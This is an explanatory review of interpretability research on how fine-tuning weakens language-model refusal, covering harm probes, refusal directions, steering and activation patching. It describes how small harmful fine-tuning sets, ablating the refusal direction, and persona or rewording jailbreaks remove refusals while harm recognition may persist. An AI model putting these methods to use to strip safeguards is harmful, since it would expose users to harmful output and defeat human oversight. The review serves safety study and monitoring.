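# How fine-tuning affects a language model's recognition of harm and its refusal

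## Recognising harm, refusing, and what fine-tuning can change

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with a fraud. Researchers call the result an aligned model. Companies and individuals often adapt an aligned model for their own purposes by fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions with their answers or worked arithmetic problems. The fine-tuned model often refuses fewer harmful requests than before. Safety-eroding fine-tuning is any further training that has this effect, intended or not.

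Suppose an aligned model declines to write a phishing email, but writes it when asked again after a company has fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts. The fine-tuning may have damaged harm recognition, which is the information in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Or that information may still be present, and the fine-tuning may have damaged refusal execution, the internal steps that turn recognised harm into a refusal. An observer cannot tell which happened from the reply alone.

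### Two explanations, two remedies

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two kinds of damage need different repairs. If a model still represents the harm but fails to use that representation, the remedy is to repair the read-out, the connection between the representation and the reply. If the representation itself has decayed, the model needs more or better safety data. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because an overseer can detect harm from a fine-tuned model's internal representations only if they still encode it.

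Zhang and colleagues studied encoded prompts, which are requests disguised by, for example, swapping Latin letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. Their argument also applies to fine-tuning because it is about how little a refusal rate alone can show about a model's recognition of harm. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, refused 92% of 100 harmful requests in plain text and 10% of 100 harmless requests on matching themes. With the letters disguised, it refused 99% of both. The rise in refusals of harmful requests looks like an improvement on its own, but the difference between the two refusal rates, which the paper calls the harm gap, fell from 0.82 to zero. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused a similar share of the disguised harmful requests, 91%, but kept a harm gap of 0.61.

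The harm gap is a better measure than the refusal rate, but it still measures behaviour. A model with a gap of zero may have lost the information about harm, or may still have it but not use it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that refusal rates alone do not show whether harmful and harmless prompts remain separable inside a model damaged by fine-tuning. Finding out requires measuring the model's activations.

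### How much refusal fine-tuning removes

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose collections of instructions and answers, made both models produce more harmful responses. Researchers have since found the same effect in newer models, though its size varies widely.

Fine-tuning on harmful data has the most drastic effect. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned models from four families on a hundred harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models' refusal rate on harmful test requests fell from more than 90% to almost zero. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning method that needs little compute. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix, so researchers can examine the whole change to the model as a separate, compact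 update.

Ordinary data do less damage, though often still a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of Dolly and Alpaca that contain no safety-related questions. They then sent each model the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark covering 44 categories of risk, and counted how many it fulfilled. Compliance rose substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests depending only on the random seed of the training run, so differences of a few points between single runs mean little. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but the checkpoints it links carry the names of the plain pretrained releases, which would have refused less to begin with.

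As a control, the same team had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model was far less harmful than after training on the human-written answers, and with Dolly its harmfulness fell below the original level after the first pass through the data. So something in the new content or its format caused most of the increase in harmfulness, and additional training by itself caused little.

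Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with five random seeds. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0%, and refusal of harmless requests fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The harm gap, which is the difference between the two rates, therefore shrank by only two points, from 75.7 to 73.7. The drop in refusal of harmful requests, taken alone, is a noticeable loss of safety, but judged by the gap, most of the change was a general drift towards answering. The model's behaviour still distinguished harmful from harmless requests nearly as well as before. This pattern fits intact recognition of harm better than lost recognition, although behaviour alone cannot prove it.

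The effect of a fine-tuning dataset on refusal varies between models in ways that are hard to predict. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned it on GSM8K, but only 49.6% after they used the same recipe with Alpaca. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from LoRA training on GSM8K in Gemma-2-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though smaller than the losses from harmful data. The weighting of the training objective also matters. When Heimann and Jacob gave the short final answer of each mathematics solution as much total weight as the long reasoning before it, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 85.7% of harmful requests instead of 81.0%, with almost the same accuracy on the problems.

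Individual examples within one dataset also differ in how they affect safety. *DataShield* (2026) ranks the samples in Alpaca and Dolly by how far each shifts a model's internal representations towards compliance. Models trained on the 1,000 highest-ranked samples complied with harmful requests most often, while those trained on the 1,000 lowest-ranked were safer than the original models.

All of these results depend on how the experimenters define a refusal. Many count a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", while others use a second model to classify the reply. Lee and colleagues applied both a phrase matcher and Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to 91,090 replies to harmful requests, and the two disagreed on about one in ten. In 92% of those disagreements, the reply contained no recognisable refusal but Llama Guard rated it safe. A model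 that refuses less often does not necessarily give more useful help with causing harm, so a fall in refusals can overstate the rise in danger.

### Tools for looking inside a model

Experiments on recognition need a model's activations, while behavioural tests need only its replies. Researchers therefore run the recognition experiments on models with public weights, most of which have between one and fourteen billion parameters. It is unclear how far the results hold for much larger proprietary models.

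A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Chat software wraps each user request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of extra tokens that marks where the user's turn ends and where the reply should begin. The experiments repeatedly use two positions in this sequence. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's request, and the last template token is the final token of the template, just before the reply begins.

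Every token passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out some details, the update for the token at position *i* in layer *l* is

*x*ᵢ(*l* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*l*) + attention(*x*₁ … *x*ᵢ) + MLP(*x*ᵢ)

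The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (a small network inside the layer) transforms the information already at that token. Because of attention, the residual stream can carry information about the whole request at both the last instruction token and the last template token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two positions differ only in whether the model has also processed the template tokens.

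A linear probe is the simplest way to test whether an activation contains some piece of information. It is a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products to give a score. Researchers fit the weights on examples, here so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. They fit a frozen probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model, because a probe refitted after fine-tuning might rely on a new difference between the two sets of requests that the original model never used.

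The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Lee and colleagues emphasise that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss a shift that stops a detector with a fixed threshold from working. For example, a probe might score harmful requests between 5 and 6 in the original model and harmless ones between 1 and 2, and raise an alarm above 3.5. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the harmful requests now score between 1 and 2 and the harmless ones below zero. The AUROC is still 1, but no request triggers the alarm. A study that reports only AUROC therefore shows whether the signal survives, but not whether an existing detector still works.

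Probe results can also mislead because of the choice of test items. Zhang and colleagues fitted a harm probe on plain-text requests and applied it to encoded versions of the same requests. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all four models, which suggested that recognition survived the encoding. On requests not used in the fitting, however, the AUROC dropped to between 0.62 and 0.81. The probe had largely been identifying individual requests, whose encoded activations lay close to their plain-text ones, so the researchers withdrew the result. The lower figures hinted at a degraded representation, but the researchers did not claim this because they had only 100 requests of each kind. They also found that request length in characters alone separated their two sets with an AUROC of 0.65.

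Testing a frozen probe on a fine-tuned model can inflate the results in a similar way, because the same request produces related activations before and after training. Lee and colleagues describe fitting their probe on the original model and testing it on the same prompts in the damaged one, so their results could be inflated.

A good probe score shows that information is available in a model, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes. Lee and colleagues use a version that may be called clean-state patching. They run the original and fine-tuned models on identical tokens and, at one chosen layer, replace the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original's, both while the model reads the prompt and at each step of the reply. If refusal returns,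 the fine-tuned model's later layers can still produce a refusal when given the original model's residual stream. Repeating the test at different layers gives the transition depth, which is the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer does.

Patching copies over everything the original model had computed up to the patched layer, including its recognition of harm and any decision to refuse that had already formed. A successful patch therefore identifies a layer from which refusal can recover, but not which part of the copied information restored it.

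### One direction for refusal

A more selective intervention treats the list of numbers in the residual stream as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving an activation along a concept's direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. The standard method for finding such a direction, called difference of means, subtracts the average activation for examples that lack a property from the average for examples that have it.

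Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this to 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and, for every layer and every template token after the instruction, computed

*r* = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

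This gave many candidate vectors per model. The team tested them on separate validation instructions and chose the one that worked best. Removing it had to prevent refusal, adding it had to cause refusal, and the model's other behaviour had to change as little as possible. The team thus selected the vector by intervening on the model, which is a stricter standard than the correlation that a probe measures.

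In every model, erasing the component of the activations along the chosen direction *r* largely stopped the model from refusing the 100 harmful requests of a standard benchmark. Adding *r* to the activations, which researchers call steering, made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, the steered Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers concluded that one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models. They added that their method of extracting it relied on several heuristics and that larger or proprietary models might differ.

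What the direction represents is less clear. When a steered model refuses a request and calls yoga dangerous, steering may have made it judge yoga to be harmful. It may also have only put the model in a refusing state, in which it gave the stock reasons that aligned models include in refusals. The method used to extract the direction can't distinguish these explanations. Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, but chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and accept nearly all ordinary ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. They acknowledged that "refusal direction" was their name for what the vector did, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

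According to Zhao and colleagues, later researchers often assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and that a model with this direction removed regards harmful requests as harmless. Zhao and colleagues list a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues among those that made this assumption, but Arditi and colleagues cite the same paper, along with one by Zou and colleagues, for the opposite view that models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct directions.

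Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness and refusal correspond to separate directions in a model's activations, which would mean that fine-tuning can remove one and leave the other intact. If a single direction carried both, training that destroyed refusal by suppressing it would also destroy recognition of harm, and retraining on safety data would be the natural remedy. Testing this requires defining each direction independently of the other. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the difference between the mean activations of refused and accepted requests at the last template token. Only harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses can show whether the two directions capture different things.

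## Evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately

The main evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied three chat models: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They collected harmful requests that the models accept and harmless ones that the models refuse, and compared the activations at the last instruction token with those at the last template token. They then steered the models along the direction found at each position to test whether each has its own effect on behaviour. Other groups extended parts of this work in 2026, mostly on newer models of similar size.

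### What the template tokens contribute

In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed only the prompt. They sent harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of bluntly worded harmful instructions, with and without the closing tokens of the chat template. They detected refusals by searching the responses for stock phrases.

| Model | Refusal rate with closing tokens | Refusal rate without them |
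|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

All three models refused less often without the closing template tokens, and Llama 3's refusal rate fell by 37 percentage points. Each prompt still contained the full request. The researchers infer that a model may not form its refusal signal until it processes those tokens.

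The drop in refusal does not establish this by itself. Developers train chat models on complete templates, so the models might refuse less because a prompt without the closing tokens is unfamiliar. Each model also kept more than half of its refusals, so refusal cannot depend entirely on the template. But the experiment raised the question of what the activation at the last instruction token contains, if not yet a finished decision to refuse.

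### Where the mismatched requests fall

Zhao and colleagues sorted requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused were harder to find than the other two kinds. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of harmful requests, so the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, which includes some categories that models often answer. They took the refused harmless requests from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company".

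The researchers then computed two averages for every layer and each of the two token positions: the mean activation of the refused harmful requests and the mean activation of the accepted harmless ones. They measured how close a new request lies to each mean using cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The score for a request with activation *h* is

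*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(*h*, mean of accepted harmless requests)

A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score places it with the accepted harmless ones.

At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Accepted harmful requests mostly lay with refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests lay with accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, the activations grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests lay with accepted harmless ones, and refused harmless requests lay with refused harmful ones. This difference between the two positions appeared in all three models. The grouping by refusal emerged in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen 2, but only in later layers in Llama 2.

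Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis at the two tokens before the end of the instruction and at every template token. On average over layers 9 to 20, the last instruction token was the only position where both mismatched groups were placed by harmfulness in all three models.

The choice of requests could explain part of the pattern. The last instruction token may be a word, a full stop or a question mark, whereas the last template token is always the same. If the harmful requests tend to end differently from the harmless ones, that difference could appear at the last instruction token and be mistaken for recognition of harm. The harmless mean also included accepted XSTest questions, which resemble the refused ones in style. But neither the endings nor the similar style explains why the same requests group by the model's behaviour a few tokens later.

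### Scoring a single request

The researchers next turned the grouping into two numbers for each request, which they call the belief of harmfulness and the belief of refusal. "Belief" here is only a name for a position in activation space. Let *a*ₗ be the request's activation at the last instruction token in layer *l*, and *b*ₗ its activation at the last template token. For a model with *L* layers,

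belief of harmfulness = (1/*L*) Σₗ [cos(*a*ₗ, *H*ₗ) − cos(*a*ₗ, *N*ₗ)]

belief of refusal = (1/*L*) Σₗ [cos(*b*ₗ, *R*ₗ) − cos(*b*ₗ, *A*ₗ)]

*H*ₗ and *N*ₗ are the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token. *R*ₗ and *A*ₗ are the mean activations of refused and accepted requests at the last template token. Each mean is taken over 100 requests, and the harmful requests used for *H*ₗ were also refused. The two scores therefore compare nearly the same kinds of requests, but at different tokens.

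Suppose a model has only two layers and refuses the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?"

| Position | Layer | Similarity to harmful or refused mean | Similarity to harmless or accepted mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last instruction token | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Last instruction token | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Last template token | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Last template token | 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

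The belief of harmfulness is −0.30, the average of −0.20 and −0.40, and the belief of refusal is +0.20, the average of +0.10 and +0.30. By these scores, the model represents the question as harmless but is still in a state that leads to refusal.

When Llama 2 refused real harmless requests, its belief of harmfulness was clearly negative. For many harmful requests that it accepted, this belief stayed positive. The harmfulness and refusal scores were fairly strongly correlated on requests that the model handled correctly. The scores are therefore usually related, and the evidence for separate representations comes from the minority of requests that the model handled incorrectly.

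Jailbreaks are prompts written to make an aligned model comply with a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks built from optimised strings of characters or role-play templates generally made the belief of refusal negative, while the belief of harmfulness sometimes stayed high. Rewording requests to sound persuasive sometimes made the belief of harmfulness negative as well. A jailbreak can therefore succeed even when the model still represents the request as harmful, though some jailbreaks also change that representation.

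### Steering towards harmfulness and towards refusal

The scores are correlational, so the researchers also tested the two directions by steering. They added each direction separately to the model's activations on harmless requests, one layer at a time. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where it made the model refuse 94% of the requests. The refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where it made the model refuse all of them.

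The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. They are nearly perpendicular, so the harmfulness direction is not just a weaker copy of the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction caused refusals less reliably in the other models, and on Llama 2 and Qwen 2 it caused far fewer than the refusal direction did. The researchers suggest that the harm signal partly determines whether a model refuses, but is sometimes not enough to trigger refusal.

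Both directions can produce refusal, so refusal alone doesn't show whether either one changes the model's judgement of harm. To test this, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which judging something more harmful makes a model less likely to produce a refusal word.

### The reply inversion task

The reply inversion task rewrites a request as a statement of what the user wants, then adds the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The prompt instructs the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, recognising harm leads the model to use words of refusal, but here it should lead the model to answer "Certainly". The "refusal rate" that the researchers plot for this task is the rate of answers such as "No", which mean that the request is harmless and are not refusals to answer.

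On Qwen 2 the answers moved as follows.

| Request | Steering | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmless | Away from refusal | Tends towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Stays "Certainly" |

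Zhao and colleagues report similar results with other wordings of the question and on Llama 3.

The harmfulness direction made models refuse harmless requests in the earlier experiment, but in this task it makes them say "Certainly". If it encouraged words of refusal, the answer would have stayed "No", and if it encouraged agreement, it would not have caused the earlier refusals. The simplest explanation of both results is that it changes how harmful the request appears to the model.

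The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Steering towards refusal pushes the model towards words such as "No", which is already the correct answer for a harmless request, so the answer would stay the same even if steering had also changed the model's judgement of harm. Steering away from refusal on harmful requests has the same problem, because it pushes the model towards "Certainly", the correct answer for those requests. The only informative result came from steering away from refusal on harmless requests, which moved the answer towards "Certainly". A drop in perceived harm could not cause that, so the refusal direction must act at least partly on the choice of words.

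In this task, the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template. When they added the refusal direction only to the instruction tokens, it had almost no effect on the answers. This control arguably supports separate roles better than the main comparison, since it tests whether the refusal direction can change the judgement of a request without also influencing the final answer. But the refusal direction may have no influence at those early positions. The wording of the prompt also mattered, and the researchers used a different question for Llama 3 because the smaller models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

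### Harm differs by category, refusal much less

A general representation of harm might consist of several more specific ones, such as for violence, fraud or privacy violations. Zhao and colleagues tested this with CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted into 11 categories. They extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category and compared them across categories. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. The refusal direction is therefore similar across categories, while the harmfulness direction varies more with the subject.

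Steering gave a similar result. In the reply inversion task, the researchers steered Qwen 2 away from harmfulness on harmful requests involving hate, harassment and violence. The model answered "No" for all of the requests when steered with the direction from that category or the one from adult content. It answered "No" for only 32% with the direction from political campaigning and 52% with the average direction over all categories. Llama 2's category directions were more alike than those of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

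A difference between categories could reflect subject matter as well as harm. For example, a direction computed from harmful questions about elections and harmless requests about other subjects would partly capture the topic of elections. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, reduced this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar topic and sentence form. One pair contrasts using a stolen identity to claim someone else's tax refund with filing one's own refund correctly. They built 100 pairs for each of the 11 CatQA categories and another 100 pooled across all of them, and used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

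For each category they computed the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and did the same for the pooled set. They then removed from each category's vector *v* the part that lies along the general harm vector *g*:

category residual = *v* − (*v* · *ĝ*) *ĝ*

Here *ĝ* is *g* scaled to length 1, and the dot product *v* · *ĝ* is the length of *v* along *ĝ*. The residual is perpendicular to the general harm vector, so it contains what the category adds to the shared representation. The researchers added the residuals to the activations of harmless requests and asked the models the reply inversion question.

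The residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content made harmless requests appear harmful most often in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the rest had little or none. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in each model, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. So some residuals carry information about harm that the general direction lacks, while others appear to add mostly information about subject matter.

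Park and colleagues also measured how often the residuals made a model refuse harmless requests. Models agreed less on how the categories ranked for refusal, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. In Qwen2.5, the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. So a residual can strongly affect the judgement of harm and hardly affect refusal, or the reverse. But these are extreme cases, and across categories the two effects were strongly correlated within each model, between 0.81 and 0.94.

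The residuals in this study have no component along the general harm direction at the layer where the researchers add them. In later layers, however, most residuals increased the activation's similarity to that direction by more than random directions did. Later layers evidently convert the residual signal into the general harm signal. A low cosine similarity between harmfulness and refusal therefore does not show that they are independent, because even directions at right angles in one layer may influence each other in later layers.

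The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Their vectors therefore come from requests on which harmfulness and refusal agree, which limits what can be concluded from the study about refusal.

### How the relation changes from layer to layer

Two 2026 studies measured the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions across layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this before developing a method that trains a model to activate both directions together. It computed the directions from 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. It took the two directions at the usual token positions but used the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests for both, so only the token position distinguishes them.

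In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the two directions peaked around layer 12 and fell through the late layers, roughly 20 to 28. Qwen2.5-7B had no comparable peak in its middle layers. Its similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, rose modestly between layers 13 and 19, and rose more sharply at layer 28. Both models have layers where the two directions are nearly unrelated, but at different depths.

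The paper reports that its structure replicates across five model families, but the evidence is thinner for Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. For these three, the researchers compared the directions at one layer per model. They chose that layer with a score that rewards low similarity between harmfulness and refusal, so it was likely to show separation. Even so, the separation between the two directions in the prompt varied by model. It was clearest in Llama and Gemma, while the directions in Mistral and Qwen were more entangled. This description of Qwen fits poorly with the low similarities reported for most of its layers.

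Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the model's own replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. Both directions come from the same positions, so any difference between them cannot be due to position. In Llama-3.1-8B their similarity was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.42 and 0.69, which they describe as closer to a single axis. The two concepts are therefore less distinct within a reply than they appear when compared across prompt positions, at least in Qwen.

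The same study examined successful jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27. Prompts that give the model a persona left the harmfulness direction active and suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that reword a request activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, and prompts that disguise it as code activated neither. The reworded prompts are hard to interpret because the model complied with them even though the refusal direction was active, so activity along that direction is evidently not sufficient for refusal. Harm also became detectable again while the model wrote its reply, including for reworded requests that it had not represented as harmful at first. Recognition of harm and refusal can thus occur separately during the reply as well as before it.

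Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separated a recognition axis from an execution axis in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by comparing activations with and without the attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention step) most responsible for refusal. For the recognition axis, they switched these heads off and fitted a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. For the execution axis, they measured how switching the heads on changed the activations for harmful requests, then subtracted the corresponding change for harmless requests. The subtraction is meant to remove effects of switching the heads on that are unrelated to refusal.

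In early layers the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers the similarity approached that of random pairs of vectors, which the researchers estimated from 1,000 pairs. They interpret the early layers as a reflex in which recognising harm works against generating a reply, and the deep layers as the stage where recognition no longer determines refusal.

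The strong early opposition may come partly from the method. Write *M*₁ and *M*₀ for the mean activations of harmful requests with the heads on and off, and *B*₁ and *B*₀ for those of harmless requests. The recognition axis then approximates *M*₀ − *B*₀, and the execution axis approximates

(*M*₁ − *M*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀) = (*M*₁ − *B*₁) − (*M*₀ − *B*₀)

The last bracket is the negative of the recognition difference, so the execution axis by construction contains a component opposed to the recognition axis. This component will dominate wherever the first bracket is small. In deep layers, a similarity near the random level would be expected if the signals were unrelated, but a noisy estimate of either axis could also produce it.

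Both studies found that the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly unrelated in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In earlier layers, one found the strongest alignment in the middle of the network, while the other found opposition at the start. The studies define the directions differently enough that these results don't contradict each other, but how the directions relate in the early layers remains uncertain.

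### Separable but connected

The steering experiments show that harmfulness and refusal are not entirely independent, since adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse nearly all harmless requests. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested the opposite intervention in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information from token to token in a running internal state instead of using attention. When they deleted the direction that separates the average harmful request from the average harmless one, the share of replies to harmful requests that Llama Guard judged unsafe rose from 10.5% to 41.5%. When they deleted a random direction instead, the share was about 9%.

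This is weak evidence about harmfulness in particular. The deleted direction came from the same kind of contrast that Arditi and colleagues used, which mixes harmfulness with refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan call this direction the refusal direction, and they did not compute separate directions at the last instruction token and the last template token. The result does show that much of the model's refusal depends on part of the difference between how it represents harmful and harmless requests.

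Other results in the same paper show that a probe can detect harm from a signal that does not control refusal. When the researchers amplified the direction their probe used to detect harm, it did not control refusal. A probe could also detect harm from the step size, which sets how much each token changes the model's running state, with an AUROC of 0.95. Holding the step size constant left the refusal rate roughly unchanged, at 95.8% compared with 91.7% otherwise, although this test covered only 24 replies.

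Codestral-Mamba-7B, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refused, and steering it along the refusal direction could not make it refuse coherently. Yet a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00. A model can therefore recognize harm even if it has hardly learned to refuse, although the wording of the harmful requests may explain part of the separation.

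The evidence is consistent with the idea that recognising harm normally contributes to refusal, but this link can fail on particular requests, and its strength differs between models and categories of harm. Exactly how the information gets from the last instruction token to the last template token remains unexplained. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work examine how attention connects the two positions.

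### Small models and narrow prompts

Most of these models have between seven and nine billion parameters, and the largest directly compared model, Phi-3, has 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and warn that they may not hold for larger models. Chua and colleagues provide the best check at a larger scale, having applied their layer score to Llama-3.1-70B. Plotted against relative depth, the scores followed nearly the same curve as in the 8-billion-parameter version. This suggests that the geometry persists at that size, but the check did not include the tests with mismatched requests or the reply inversion task.

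The prompts are also narrow. Most harmful examples come from collections of short, direct requests, while the harmless ones come from general instructions that differ in topic and style. Park and colleagues address this difference with paired requests, but they cover only one list of categories and detect refusals by stock phrases. The harmfulness score also transferred poorly in some cases. When used as a detector called Latent Guard, it missed most of the harmful items in a moderation dataset from another source until the researchers added examples from that dataset.

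The mismatched requests are the most informative but the least representative. The accepted harmful requests come from categories that models often answer, and some may be less clearly harmful than AdvBench requests. The refused harmless requests mostly contain words such as "kill" or "strangle". It is uncertain whether the same separation would appear for long conversations, requests in other languages, or requests that only some people consider harmful.

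## Whether harm recognition survives fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and leave its recognition of harm intact. They fine-tuned chat models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The fine-tuned models accepted harmful requests that were not in the training data, but their belief of harmfulness at the last instruction token was almost the same as before. Adding more training examples made little difference.

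Latent Guard, the detector built on this score, labels a request harmful when the score is positive, so it would still flag requests that the fine-tuned models now accept.

The experiment reports scores only for harmful requests, so it would not show whether harmless requests had started to look more harmful, which would also shrink the separation between the two. The main text also doesn't specify whether the reference points were the original model's average activations or averages recomputed for each fine-tuned model. Recomputed averages would move along with the activations and could hide a shift.

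The training data were also close to what each model would write itself, because the researchers obtained the compliant answers by steering the same models away from refusal. Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers to ordinary questions did much less damage than training on human-written ones, so harmful answers in an unfamiliar style might disturb the activations more. Zhao and colleagues limit their claim to "the tested narrow finetuning attack".

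They also report that the refusal representation changed little, which is harder to explain. The models now accepted requests they had previously refused, so one would expect the activations at the last template token to move towards those of accepted requests. If these activations did not move, the important change happened somewhere that neither score measures, perhaps in the steps that turn the refusal signal into words. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may mainly affect the style of a model's responses.

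### A frozen probe on six fine-tuned models

Lee and colleagues ran a broader test on the six models that refused almost nothing after training on a hundred harmful examples. Two were built on Llama 3.1, two were OLMo 2 models, and the others were Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They had trained each model with three random seeds on requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels.

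For each original model, the researchers fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the last input token, at four depths (layers 9, 14, 19 and 24 in a 32-layer model). They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. At 100 examples, AUROCs ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 over 72 measurements (six models, four depths and three seeds). For Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 0.892 to 0.997 over 24 measurements with 5 to 100 examples.

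These scores are more informative than many earlier ones because of how the test prompts were chosen. A classifier that uses only word frequencies separates AdvBench requests from ordinary Alpaca instructions with an AUROC of 0.992, so a high probe score on those sets would be weak evidence that a model recognizes harm. Lee and colleagues therefore took both harmful and harmless prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They labeled 200 prompts harmful because the dataset includes seriously unsafe answers to them, and 200 harmless because it includes only safe answers. A harmful request that happened to receive only safe answers would be mislabeled as harmless.

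The highest Llama scores after fine-tuning exceed the original model's cross-validated range of 0.958 to 0.973, probably because the researchers tested the frozen probes on the prompts used to fit them.

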